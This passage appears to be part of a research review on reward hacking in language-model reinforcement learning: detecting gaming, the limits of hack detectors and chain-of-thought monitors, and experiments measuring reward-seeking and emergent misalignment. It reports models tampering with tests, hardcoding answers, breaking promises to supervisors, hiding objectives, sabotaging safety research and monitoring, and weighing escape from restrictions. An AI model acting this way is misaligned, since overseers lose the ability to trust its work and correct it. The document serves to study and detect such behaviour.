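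A mismatch in conditions fits these details better. The gap was already 13 points at step 0, before the run could have caused any gaming or overfitting, and on two GPUs it was smaller at step 240 than at the start. Sampling temperature also affects scores. On a standard 500-problem test, Zhou and colleagues' GRPO model scored 73.8% at a temperature of 1, the setting used in training, and 66.8% at 0.1. The untrained model did better at the lower temperature, so training had apparently fitted the policy to the noise present during training.

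*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that changing the number of GPUs or the batch size can significantly change a model's output because of rounding, even when the model always picks the most likely token. A related problem arises during training, where one program usually generates the rollouts and another computes the updates. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the two programs assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical parameters. According to *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), this alone can destabilise a run. The drop at step 240 therefore looks more like instability or a mismatch than gaming, though the published figures aren't enough to be sure.

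A team that sees such a gap can separate the explanations with three checks on the same checkpoint:

| Check | If gaming | If overfitting | If mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrade the training rollouts more strictly | Score falls | Little change | Little change |
| Run the training problems under evaluation settings | Little change | Little change | Score falls |
| Run new problems under training settings, with the training grader | Little change, if the loophole is still there | Score falls | Little change |

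Regrading is the most direct test for gaming. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, scored programs with both the incomplete test suite that set the reward and a complete one. The pass rate on the incomplete suite rose to 86%, while the pass rate on the complete suite peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%. Because both suites scored the same programs, differences in hardware or in the choice of problems can't explain the gap.

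But not all of that gap was gaming. Programs that passed the training tests but only part of the complete suite became more common before outright exploits became dominant. A widening gap is a reason to read rollouts, but it doesn't show how many of them are hacks.

### Building a hack detector

A detector has to label individual rollouts, so someone must first define a hack. Deng and colleagues count a rollout as a hack if the model supplies a harmful test function, even if its solution is correct. A test function is harmful if it passes a placeholder that only returns 0, rejects a known correct solution, or is strictly weaker than the real tests.

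Including correct solutions seems right for monitoring, because the same test function would earn full reward on a problem the model can't solve. It does cause some false alarms, because the real suites typically contain dozens of cases, and a short set of tests written in good faith might count as strictly weaker.

For their second loophole, where the model could pass by satisfying only the examples in the prompt, Deng and colleagues used a much stricter label, counting a program as a hack only if it passes every example and fails every hidden test. This avoids mislabelling a genuine solution that misses edge cases. But a program that memorises the examples and otherwise returns 0 isn't counted as a hack if 0 is the right answer to even one hidden test. Hack rates measured under definitions that differ this much aren't comparable.

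Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, compared three ways to detect gaming by already trained coding agents on 154 hard programming problems: hidden tests, a check for edited test files, and a language model acting as judge. Some legitimate solutions failed a hidden test, while three of Claude Code's solutions passed them all despite relying on a shortcut that wasn't generally valid. The check for edited files flagged Google's Gemini CLI six times for deleting the test script, but its solution was correct each time, and it probably deleted the script out of a habit of tidying up.

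Nine of the problems had faulty graders, which either accepted only one of several valid answers or included tests that broke the problem's own rules. Hardcoding or tampering was practically the only way to pass some of them. OpenAI's Codex hardcoded answers on four of these nine and on one of the other 145. When flags cluster on a few problems, it is worth checking the grader before blaming the model.

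Gabor and colleagues gave the judge the problem and the final solution file, which may not show that the agent edited a test. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, gives its judges more information: the files the agent read and wrote, its calls to the evaluator, and its scores on public and hidden data. The judges first decide whether an improvement is genuine and, if it isn't, which kind of exploit produced it.

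### What a flag is worth when gaming is rare

The GPT-5 judge flagged 12 of 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code as hacks. Three of these were false alarms, and the judge missed two real hacks. These counts imply 11 real hacks, although Gabor and colleagues also give the total as 12. If there were 11, the judge's detection rate t was 9 in 11, or 82%, and its false-alarm rate f was 3 in 297, or about 1%.

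Now suppose that 1% of 10,000 training rollouts game the reward. The detector catches about 82 of the 100 hacks but also flags about 100 of the 9,900 honest rollouts, so fewer than half of its flags are right. In general, if a share p of rollouts game the reward, the share of flags that are right is

p·t / ( p·t + (1 − p)·f )

| Rollouts that game | Rollouts flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
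| 0.1% | 1.1% | 7% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 45% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 90% |
| 50% | 41% | 99% |

The detector is least reliable early in a run, when catching gaming would be most useful. Its error rates are also rough estimates. Because the false-alarm rate is based on three false alarms, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 3%. If 1% of rollouts involve gaming, 80% of flags would be correct at the low end of that range and 22% at the high end. The detection rate may be an overestimate, since people mainly reviewed submissions that some detector had flagged.

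It is easier to estimate the overall rate of gaming than to tell whether any one rollout involves it. If a share F of rollouts is flagged, the share that involves gaming is p = (F − f) / (t − f), where t is the share of gaming rollouts that are flagged and f is the share of other rollouts that are flagged. If t and f stayed the same, a rise in flags from 1.8% to 5% would mean that gaming had grown from 1% to about 4.9%. Both rates may shift because the policy's style changes during training, so someone should regularly read a random sample of flagged and unflagged rollouts and update them.

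Requiring two detectors to agree removes many false alarms only if they make different mistakes. All seven judges that Gabor and colleagues tested raised at least one false alarm on the nine faulty problems. Published accuracy scores can also make a detector look better than it is. *RH-Detect* (2026) reports pooled AUROC values from 0.817 to 0.962 for ordinary language models on its main set of examples. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random hack as more suspicious than a random honest example. It doesn't depend on how common hacks are, so if only 1% of examples are hacks, most of the alarms from a detector with a high AUROC can still be false. The four strongest models were also less accurate on long tasks involving tools.

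The number of rollouts inspected also limits detection. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a monitor that reads three examples from each of 16 evenly spaced training steps. It dates the onset of gaming to the earliest suspicious step if later steps support it. When 10% of rollouts involve gaming, three examples have only a 27% chance of including one, so even a monitor that judged every example correctly would often date the onset too late.

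### Abilities that appear before widespread gaming

Beigi and colleagues looked for a change that appears before gaming becomes common. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems with three known loopholes. A program could return an object that compares as equal to anything, exit the test process early, or alter the test framework's configuration file.

At each checkpoint they gave the model a fixed set of problems with submitted programs. They asked whether each program solved the problem, whether a limited test suite would accept it, and whether there was a concrete way it could pass such a suite while failing the task. The model saw no test results. Two other language models scored each answer from 0 to 5, and their averaged labels agreed with human reviewers on 92% of the audited examples.

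Beigi and colleagues also looked for the three abilities in the model's internal activations. For each ability, they subtracted the average activation before low-scoring answers from the average before high-scoring ones. They then measured how far activations at other checkpoints pointed in the resulting direction.

| What appears | Step, from activations | Step, from answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a program is correct | 22 | 27 |
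| Predicting what the tests will accept | 43 | 47 |
| Explaining how to exploit the gap | 96 | 103 |

Sustained hacking began at about step 164. Beigi and colleagues define sustained hacking as a hack rate of at least 25% at two consecutive evaluations. A hack scores at least 80% on the training tests and below 10% on the complete suite.

To forecast hacking, they combined the answers into one score, the share of known hacks for which the model scored at least 4 on all three questions. A score of about 0.55 meant sustained hacking was around 20 steps away, 0.35 meant around 40 steps, and 0.15 meant more than 60.

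The score helps predict later hacking even when the current hack rate is known. Among 200 checkpoints from before the onset, those with high scores but hack rates below 5% averaged a 37% hack rate twenty steps later, compared with 25% for those with low scores that were already hacking 15–30% of the time.

These forecasts come from the same kind of run used to set the thresholds, so they still need testing on new tasks. The score also requires a collection of known hacks, and the activation directions come from step 200, after hacking was established. A team would therefore need an earlier run in which the model had learned to hack, and the method might miss a new kind of loophole. The abilities also don't precede the first hack. In an example from Beigi and colleagues, the model is already using the object that equals anything at step 40 and defends it as a correct solution. By step 140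 it acknowledges that the trick doesn't solve the problem and submits it anyway. Hacking early may be part of how the model learns to explain its hacks.

A high score doesn't mean the model is currently gaming. At step 180, Beigi and colleagues switched a copy of the model to rewards from the complete suite. Its hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but its score stayed at about 0.73. When they restored the flawed reward after 80 steps, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps. The high score would therefore have been a false alarm about the model's current behaviour but an accurate warning of how easily it could relapse. Finding out whether the model's goal had changed would need a separate test.

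Some evidence suggests that the abilities help cause hacking. Removing all three activation directions lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on coding tasks without an evaluator fell only from 61% to 59%. The removal also increased ordinary failures, which limits its use as a fix. Across checkpoints, the score explained 77% of the variation in harmful answers to questions unrelated to coding. This correlation is weaker evidence than the 77% suggests because both the score and the harmful answers increased during training, although the score rose about 45 steps earlier.

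### Reading the model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and another model can check it for signs of gaming. This takes less work than asking every checkpoint separate questions, but it misses more. In Beigi and colleagues' run, the written reasoning omitted about a third of the understanding of exploits that direct questions revealed.

Yan and Hewitt (2026) found a much larger shortfall in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They trained three models, with about 20 to 120 billion parameters, on tasks where the reward contradicted the instructions. One task set a word limit but rewarded responses that exceeded it. Another asked for a fair comparison of two equally good responses but rewarded a preference for the one from Google's Gemini. The third asked for correct code but rewarded code that passed only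 some of the tests.

The trained models hacked in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for models trained on the correct reward. A monitor that saw the task and the reasoning, but not the answer, flagged only 18% of the hacks.

The reasoning mostly discussed the task as the prompt described it. On the word-limit task, models reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote up to three times as much. On the coding task, two models' reasoning sometimes shrank to a phrase such as "Output code". A stronger monitor caught more hacks on these two tasks but none on the comparison task, where the reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response. The monitor did no better on average when Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, so the problem does not depend on an explicit contradiction.

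The 18% figure probably understates what a practical monitor could do, since the monitor would normally see the answer too and could catch an overlong response just by counting words. These hacks also need little planning, whereas a model that has to work out how to alter a test framework may have more reason to write its plan down. Still, reasoning that sounds honest is weak evidence of an honest rollout, though an explicit plan to cheat is a good reason to stop and investigate. According to several studies that Yan and Hewitt cite, including one from 2025 by Bowen Baker and colleagues, training against such a monitor can make it less informative. This is a concern for any penalty based on a detector.

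Yan and Hewitt also tried to infer what the reward favours from the rollouts, without relying on the model's own account. They sampled responses to 50 held-out prompts every ten steps and selected the five prompts whose rewards varied most. They then asked another language model to describe what distinguished high-scoring responses from low-scoring ones. To choose among eight descriptions, they put each into the untrained model's prompt and kept the one that raised the model's reward most. The results included preferences for responses longer than 1,351 words and for Gemini's responses regardless of quality.

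They did this after training had finished, but a team could apply the same procedure during training to the rollouts collected so far. The team wouldn't need to know about the loophole beforehand, and someone who knows the intended objective could read the description and judge whether it matches. The procedure does need some high-scoring hacks to compare with other responses, so it can't describe an exploit that hasn't yet appeared in the samples.

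## Testing whether a goal has changed or only a habit

Describing what high-scoring rollouts have in common shows what the reward favours, but not what the trained system would do if the reward favoured different behaviour. Suppose a coding model has learned to pass its tests by rewriting the test file. It may have learned only that trick, or a set of tricks that each suit one kind of task. Or it may have learned reward-seeking, which means choosing behaviour according to what it predicts the grader will reward. Any of these could produce the same hack rate on the training problems.

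To tell them apart, someone has to find a situation in which they lead to different actions. If A and B are two candidate goals, the observed behaviour changes the odds between them as follows:

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(behaviour | A) / P(behaviour | B)

When A and B predict the same behaviour, the likelihood ratio is 1, so observing that behaviour doesn't change the odds, however many times it is repeated.

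### Moving the coin

The standard example is CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles. It earns a reward of 10 for touching a coin and nothing for anything else. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so going for the coin and simply running right earned the same reward. When they put the coin in random reachable places, the agents still dealt with the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

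*CoinRun* (2023) reports results for a similar agent, trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels. With the coin in random places, this agent reached it in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The first figure is weak evidence that the agent was partly pursuing the coin, because an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it while crossing a level. The 3.63-point difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison by counting how often their agents would have touched an invisible coin.

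A short test is enough to tell whether an agent pursues the coin or only runs right when the two behaviours have very different success rates. Suppose the first would reach the coin in 95% of levels and the second in 55%. Each coin reached shifts the odds towards pursuing the coin by a factor of about 1.7, and each coin missed shifts them towards running right by a factor of 9. If the agent reaches 11 coins in 20 levels, the combined shift is towards running right, by a factor of about 950,000.

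This calculation compares only the candidates someone has thought of. An agent that heads for the wall at the end of the level would behave just like one that runs right, even with the coin moved. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it reached the wall, so "run right" was the better description. The critic, a part of the training algorithm that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. An auditor who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have wrongly concluded that the agent was trying to reach the wall.

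Langosco and colleagues also considered whether a policy has a goal at all. In a small gridworld, they compared how probable a policy's path would be if it were heading for some particular square with how probable it would be if it followed a rule with no destination. One policy went to the goal's old location from wherever it started. The calculation gave a probability of over 99.9% that this policy was goal-directed, so in the terms used here it had the wrong goal. Another policy had memorised a sequence of moves and behaved randomly when its starting point changed. Its probability of being goal-directed was about 7%, which suggests it had only a habit.

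The calculation soon becomes intractable as environments grow. A rough substitute is to change the starting point or block the usual route, then check whether the system still reaches the same outcome.

Moving the coin during training can change what the agent learns. When Langosco and colleagues randomised its position in 2% of training levels, agents pursued the coin much more often, and more randomisation increased this further. If an agent that ignores the coin still reaches it in about 55% of the randomised levels, it loses less than 1% of the available reward across all training levels, so a very small penalty was enough to change the agents' behaviour. Shah and colleagues spread the coin over the rightmost 20% of each training level, and their agent could then handle coins placed anywhere in a level.

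Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, then varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner. The agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. The amount of variety needed differs between tasks, so trainers can't rely on a fixed amount.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Varying the training levels works because an agent with the wrong goal then earns less reward. But a reward-seeking model that correctly predicts its grader earns full reward however varied the training is. Wherever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, this model acts just like one that pursues the intended objective.

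To test whether a goal or only a habit has changed, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, altered what models believe about the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends causally on its beliefs about what the grader prefers. A "belief" here is just information that the model has absorbed and acts on.

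A simpler test is to state the grader's preference in the prompt, which sometimes reveals that a model is seeking reward. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray metadata described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. However, a capable model may disbelieve such a statement or recognise it as a test. The answer can also be misleading. In another example, a model sided with the user because, according to its written reasoning, graders would reward that choice. It was seeking reward, but its answer alone would suggest that it wasn't.

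Højmark and colleagues instead used synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model further on invented articles, memos and papers that treat some claim as true. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a feature of computer code with two mutually exclusive options, neither of them better. One example is whether a program builds a list with a compact expression called a list comprehension or with an explicit for-loop.
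2. Choose a rival to the grader. The rivals were the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control that should matter little, an invented EU law.
3. Generate two opposite sets of documents. In one, the grader prefers comprehensions and the rival prefers loops. In the other, the preferences are reversed. Each authority gets about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens, in each set.
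4. Finetune one copy of the model on each set.
5. Give both copies the same programming tasks, and count how often each one uses comprehensions.

The documents describe what the authorities prefer but never how AI models respond, because the model might just imitate responses it had read about.

The rival is necessary because a model can infer one authority's preferences from another's. In early experiments without a rival, Højmark and colleagues tested a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After documents stated that EU law required comprehensions, the model reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law and adopted comprehensions. Similarly, a model might follow the grader's preference because it infers that users share it. This inference is much harder to make when the documents state that users want the opposite.

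The grader gap is

R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

where G is the grader, D is the rival, and R is the share of valid solutions that have feature f. Suppose the copy that believes the grader prefers comprehensions uses them in 70% of its solutions, and the other copy uses them in 30%. The grader gap is 40 percentage points. A model that uses comprehensions 80% of the time whatever it believes has a gap of zero, so a general liking for the feature cancels out. A negative gap means that the model sides with the rival.

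Percentage points understate changes near 0% or 100%, so Højmark and colleagues mostly report the gap in log-odds, log(R / (1 − R)). The gap between rates of 70% and 30% is 1.69, the same as between 98% and 90%, which differ by only 8 points.

### Checking the measure on models with known preferences

Højmark and colleagues first tested the measure on models they had trained to have known preferences. They finetuned three copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the comprehension gaps favoured the authority each model had been trained to please. For the model trained to please the grader, the gap between grader and user was 81 points in the grader's favour.

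On the other three sets of tasks, the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the measure, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and the user-pleasing model had learned its preference less robustly than the other two. Their explanation seems plausible, since the user-pleasing model's gaps had moved towards the user compared with the original model's. But the sign of a single gap can still mislead, so a change between two versions of a model is better evidence.

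If one authority's documents are more convincing than the other's, that could also bias the gap measured at a single checkpoint. This difference is less likely to explain a change in the gap between checkpoints that saw the same documents.

The planted preferences came from a small amount of finetuning on example responses, so they may be shallower than anything a long reinforcement learning run produces. The validation shows that the method can detect preferences of this kind, but not how well it detects others.

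### Reward-seeking during an o3 training run

Højmark and colleagues then measured four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so these were not the models OpenAI released. For each checkpoint, they finetuned 36 models, one for each combination of three features, six pairs of authorities and two directions of belief.

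The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, rose from the early to the late checkpoints against every rival. When neither authority was the grader, the gap stayed flat or changed comparatively little, so it is unlikely that the later checkpoints had simply become more responsive to authorities in general. Højmark and colleagues also checked whether later checkpoints absorbed the documents better or reasoned for longer, but neither adequately explained the rise.

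The estimated probability of an increase, rounded to three decimal places, was 1.000 for each pair that included the grader. This estimate accounts for the limited number of sampled responses but not for variation between training runs, because there was only one run. The increase was clear on the short Python tasks and on a task involving a promise, but smaller and less certain on two others.

Choices about quotation marks and loops are morally neutral, so a model gives up little by following the grader on them. A second experiment tested honesty instead. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded completing tasks at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for the task. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

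| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

Each rate comes from about 300 attempts, so sampling error can't account for the difference between checkpoints. The gap was also small early and large late in a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

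Finetuning the late checkpoint on documents in which the leadership demanded honesty left its rate of broken promises at 87%, close to where it began. Documents in which the grader demanded honesty almost eliminated the broken promises. For the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting point. Højmark and colleagues suspect that training on so much text about honesty made both checkpoints somewhat more honest, regardless of who demanded it. That effect should largely cancel out in the difference between the rates after the two sets of documents.

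In one rollout chosen as an example, the late checkpoint's written reasoning cited the leadership's view of lying, predicted that the grader would run unit tests, and concluded with a decision to make the promise and break it. Written reasoning rarely shows the motive this clearly. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%.

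### Do models that game their reward also seek it?

A high hack rate doesn't show whether a model's goal has changed or only a habit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a research summary on OpenAI's alignment blog, points out that a model can learn to skip difficult tests without reasoning about reward. Conversely, a reward-seeking model may behave well while its grader rewards good behaviour.

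Højmark and colleagues measured two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks until the models edited the unit tests. On the short Python tasks, the average grader gap for comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 points in the version that edited the tests. For Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it rose from 2 points to 15.

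The gpt-oss result is hard to explain as a habit of editing tests. The documents never mentioned that exploit, and editing a test file has nothing to do with how a program builds a list. This model seems to have become more responsive to the grader's preferences in general.

The evidence for Kimi K2.5 is weaker. Against the user, its gap rose only from 0 to 7 points. On the task involving a promise, its gaps were smaller or negative, with wide margins of error. Redwood separately had the impression that Kimi absorbed the training less and reasoned less openly about reward, which fits the smaller gap. The documents also concerned OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may have less effect on another company's model. Together, the results for the two models suggest that learning to hack can increase reward-seeking, but not by a predictable amount.

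A small gap is hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise the documents and the finetuning many times before the method worked reliably, and on some tasks the models seldom recalled the documents. An auditor who finds no gap should first check that the same documents produce one in a model trained to please the grader. Finetuning also changes the model, and Højmark and colleagues didn't compare the models before and after on a broad range of unrelated prompts. More capable models may eventually detect implanted beliefs.

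### Exploiting errors that a model has only read about

An auditor can also hold some of the grader's errors out of training and see whether the system exploits them anyway. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. These included giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong there, and preferring a style of variable name that Python programmers normally avoid.

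The researchers first trained a model on synthetic documents that described all 52 errors, but it exploited them about as often as before. They then used example responses and reinforcement learning to train it to exploit 47 of the errors. They removed any example in which one of the other five could have applied, and their simulated reward model was indifferent to those five.

For each error, Marks and colleagues divided the number of responses that exploited it by the number in which it could have applied. The rate for the chocolate error, for instance, included only responses containing a recipe. The average rate rose for the 47 trained errors, as expected, but also rose substantially for the five the model had only read about.

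A second test used errors that appeared in none of the documents. The prompt contained several news articles, one of which reported that reward models like unnecessary code blocks, followed by a question about a different article. The model tended to put code blocks in its answer. The test measured how much more often the model adopted the preferences of reward models than those of other entities, so the mention of code blocks in the prompt can't by itself explain the result.

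If the model had learned only a set of 47 tricks, we would expect neither finding. Marks and colleagues conclude that the model's objective was to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly. By "objective" they mean roughly what "effective goal" means here.

The study shows that training on some errors can produce a general tendency. It is weaker evidence that ordinary training does so, because the researchers made the generalisation easy. In the documents the model was given, all 52 behaviours had the same explanation, and training then rewarded most of those behaviours. A model that finds a few flaws in its grader has much less information to generalise from.

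Marks and colleagues also trained the model to conceal its objective, then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them about this training. The three teams with access to the model and its training data all uncovered the objective by finding the documents about reward models. The fourth could only prompt the model and failed, which suggests that asking a model about its goals is a poor substitute for these tests.

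### Does reward become the goal?

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that we shouldn't expect reinforcement learning to produce systems that mainly want reward. In his view, reward strengthens whatever led to it, whether or not the system has a concept of reward.

Alex Turner gives the example of a robot that puts rubbish in a bin while a person presses a button to reward it. Each reward updates the robot, strengthening whatever produced this behaviour, such as recognising rubbish and moving towards it. Later, the robot learns that pressing the button causes these updates. It has never earned reward by thinking about the button, so training has given it no inclination to press it. A sufficiently capable robot might even avoid the button, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of putting rubbish away.

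This fits the policy gradient, which directly reinforces only the behaviour that appears in rollouts. Turner disputes the usual reply, which is that training selects for systems that earn a lot of reward, and a system that wants reward will earn the most. Turner thinks the same argument would wrongly predict that people mainly try to maximise their genetic fitness, because evolution selected for it. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever goes along with it. If an agent is rewarded for reaching the only red object in the training environment, selection favours an agent that seeks red objects just as much as one that seeks reward.

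In a comment on Turner's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objects that these alternatives are not equally good. He argues that once a system understands its situation well, choosing actions it expects to earn reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, unless the reward matches the task perfectly, which he considers an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, suggests that the answer depends on where reward and task differ. If they differ only when the system seizes control of the reward, a system that cares about the task may never encounter a reason to change. If they differ slightly almost everywhere, as they probably do with human ratings, thinking about the reward brings a small advantage almost every time.

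The disagreement seems to depend mainly on this, and most rewards in use are closer to Finnveden's second case. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues is one reason to expect such mismatches.

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris have developed the selection argument further in what they call the behavioural selection model. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes it as a way of working out which patterns of reasoning act during training in ways that preserve their own influence on the AI's later behaviour. Reward-seeking is one such pattern. Another is scheming, in which the AI seeks reward so that training will leave it able to pursue some long-term goal. A "kludge" of narrower aims, such as hardcoding test cases and flattering users, could do just as well. All three would game the reward whenever possible, so selection on behaviour alone can't decide between them.

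Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) gives two reasons why training might still favor reward-seeking. Reward-seeking applies in every context, so more kinds of task reinforce it than reinforce any narrow trick. It also doesn't require the extra reasoning that scheming does about when to stop seeking reward, and a model that never used that reasoning in training might lose it. Redwood Research doesn't consider the outcome certain, and it applies the same argument to related goals, such as wanting to be deployed.

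The argument about context implies that more varied training should favour reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* finds this in a toy mathematical model. The less likely reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to dominate. On logarithmic scales, the boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line.

The growth rule for raw rewards gives a similar result. Suppose training covers N kinds of task. On each one, a task-specific habit starts with probability h and reward-seeking with probability r, and both earn the same reward. While a behaviour is rare, it grows in proportion to its probability. The habit grows only through its own task, but reward-seeking grows through all N if the same parameters produce it everywhere. Early growth is therefore proportional to h for the habit and N·r for reward-seeking, so reward-seeking takes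 over if N is greater than h/r. With h = 1% and r = 0.01%, this requires more than 100 kinds of task, or more than 200 if r is halved.

These numbers are only illustrative, because real tasks overlap and real parameters are never so neatly shared. But they show why the starting model matters. A robot that begins with no concept of reward has an r of practically zero, while a language model that has read about graders, benchmarks and reinforcement learning has a higher one. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* also finds that the solution a model learns can depend on the strategies it explores first.

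Turner's position on language models is less opposed to the selection argument than his title suggests. He limits the essay to policy-gradient methods and similar algorithms, accepts that a broad range of tasks might reinforce thinking about reward, and says he hasn't analysed training that starts from a pretrained language model. He also expects reward to become a secondary value in generally intelligent systems.

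### Observations that would favour each explanation

An auditor who suspects reward-seeking can compare the following predictions. They assume that the system is capable enough to act on what it knows.

| Change | One trick | A set of tricks | Reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the usual exploit and leave one of a different kind | No gaming | Gaming only if the set covers the new exploit | Gaming by the new route |
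| Instil the belief that the grader penalises the usual exploit | Exploit continues | Exploits continue | Exploit stops |
| Instil an arbitrary belief about the grader's taste | No change | No change | Behaviour follows the belief |

Turner proposes a stricter criterion, under which a system is a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. One half of the promise experiment comes close to offering this choice. When the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task done, the late o3 checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time, even though it needed the forbidden tool for the task. A commitment to honesty can't be the whole explanation, because the same checkpoint kept its promise only 13% of the time when the documents said the opposite.

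The evidence favours the selection argument for this checkpoint on this kind of task, but it doesn't show that reward was the model's main goal. The grader gap compares the grader with one rival at a time, and something Højmark and colleagues didn't test might have influenced the model more than either. They also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of tasks, since a model might think about graders when it writes code but not in ordinary conversation.

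Researchers could test the dispute more directly by varying the diversity of training. They could train several copies of one model on the same number of rollouts, drawn from few kinds of task for some copies and many for others, and measure the grader gap in each. A gap that grows with the number of kinds would support the selection argument, while one that stays small even when the rewards contain many exploitable errors would support Turner. Data from the o3 run can't settle this because they come from earlier and later points in a single course of training.

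None of these measurements distinguishes a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other objective, for example by avoiding modification. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that either is possible. Both models follow the grader as long as its approval affects what happens next. The difference matters for safety because the second model has no reason to keep seeking approval once the grader can no longer affect its other objective.

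Theory doesn't settle whether a model is more likely to pursue goals within an episode or beyond it. In *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, Anders thinks that reinforcement learning favours models that care only about reward in the current episode, but that what a model learned before reinforcement learning might favour longer-term goals.

Redwood Research describes an experiment, the "honest test", that could distinguish a model that values reward in the current episode from one that uses reward to gain influence later. Developers truthfully offer the model full control over its own parameters and training process inside an isolated environment. The first kind of model should set its reward to the maximum, even if this means that the developers never deploy it, while the second should decline. The test works only if the model believes the offer, but it has good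 reason to suspect that the developers will interrupt it and train the behaviour away. If they do, the model may learn not to believe the next offer.

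## Judging how far learned gaming spreads

Measuring how a model responds to its grader on programming tasks doesn't show how it behaves elsewhere. To find out whether gaming spreads, researchers train a model on tasks it can game and then test it on other kinds of tasks. In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on a series of gameable tasks, starting with ones they could game by flattering the user, and then gave them access to the code that computed their reward. The models rewrote that code in well under 1% of attempts, but they had never been trained to do so.

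Later experiments with more capable models produced conflicting results. Some models that learned to cheat on programming tests also lied about their goals and sabotaged safety research, while others cheated just as readily but showed no sign of doing either.

### When cheating came with broad misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. In the original 2025 study, Jan Betley and colleagues finetuned models on insecure code. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026), the finetuned model then gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. For instance, its ideas for making money all involved theft and violence. The effect didn't appear when the user wanted insecure code for a cybersecurity class. So the spread seems to depend on both the behaviour and how the model interprets it.

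Those models copied written examples, but Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes two versions of Anthropic's experiment. The model learned about three ways to cheat on coding tests, such as ending the test process early, from synthetic documents in one version and from its prompt in the other. Beigi and colleagues used the same three exploits. In both versions, Anthropic then trained the model by reinforcement learning in coding environments from its production training.

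The model learned to cheat pervasively, and its behaviour on six unrelated tests also got worse. CyberScoop's *Claude breaks bad if you teach it to cheat* reports that the model sabotaged safety research, disrupted monitoring, framed colleagues and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*.

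In another test, a group of hackers offered to free the model from its restrictions if it planted a backdoor. The model refused, but CyberScoop reports that its reasoning weighed the chance to remove its safety constraints against the risk of getting caught. A test that recorded only actions would have counted the refusal as good behaviour.

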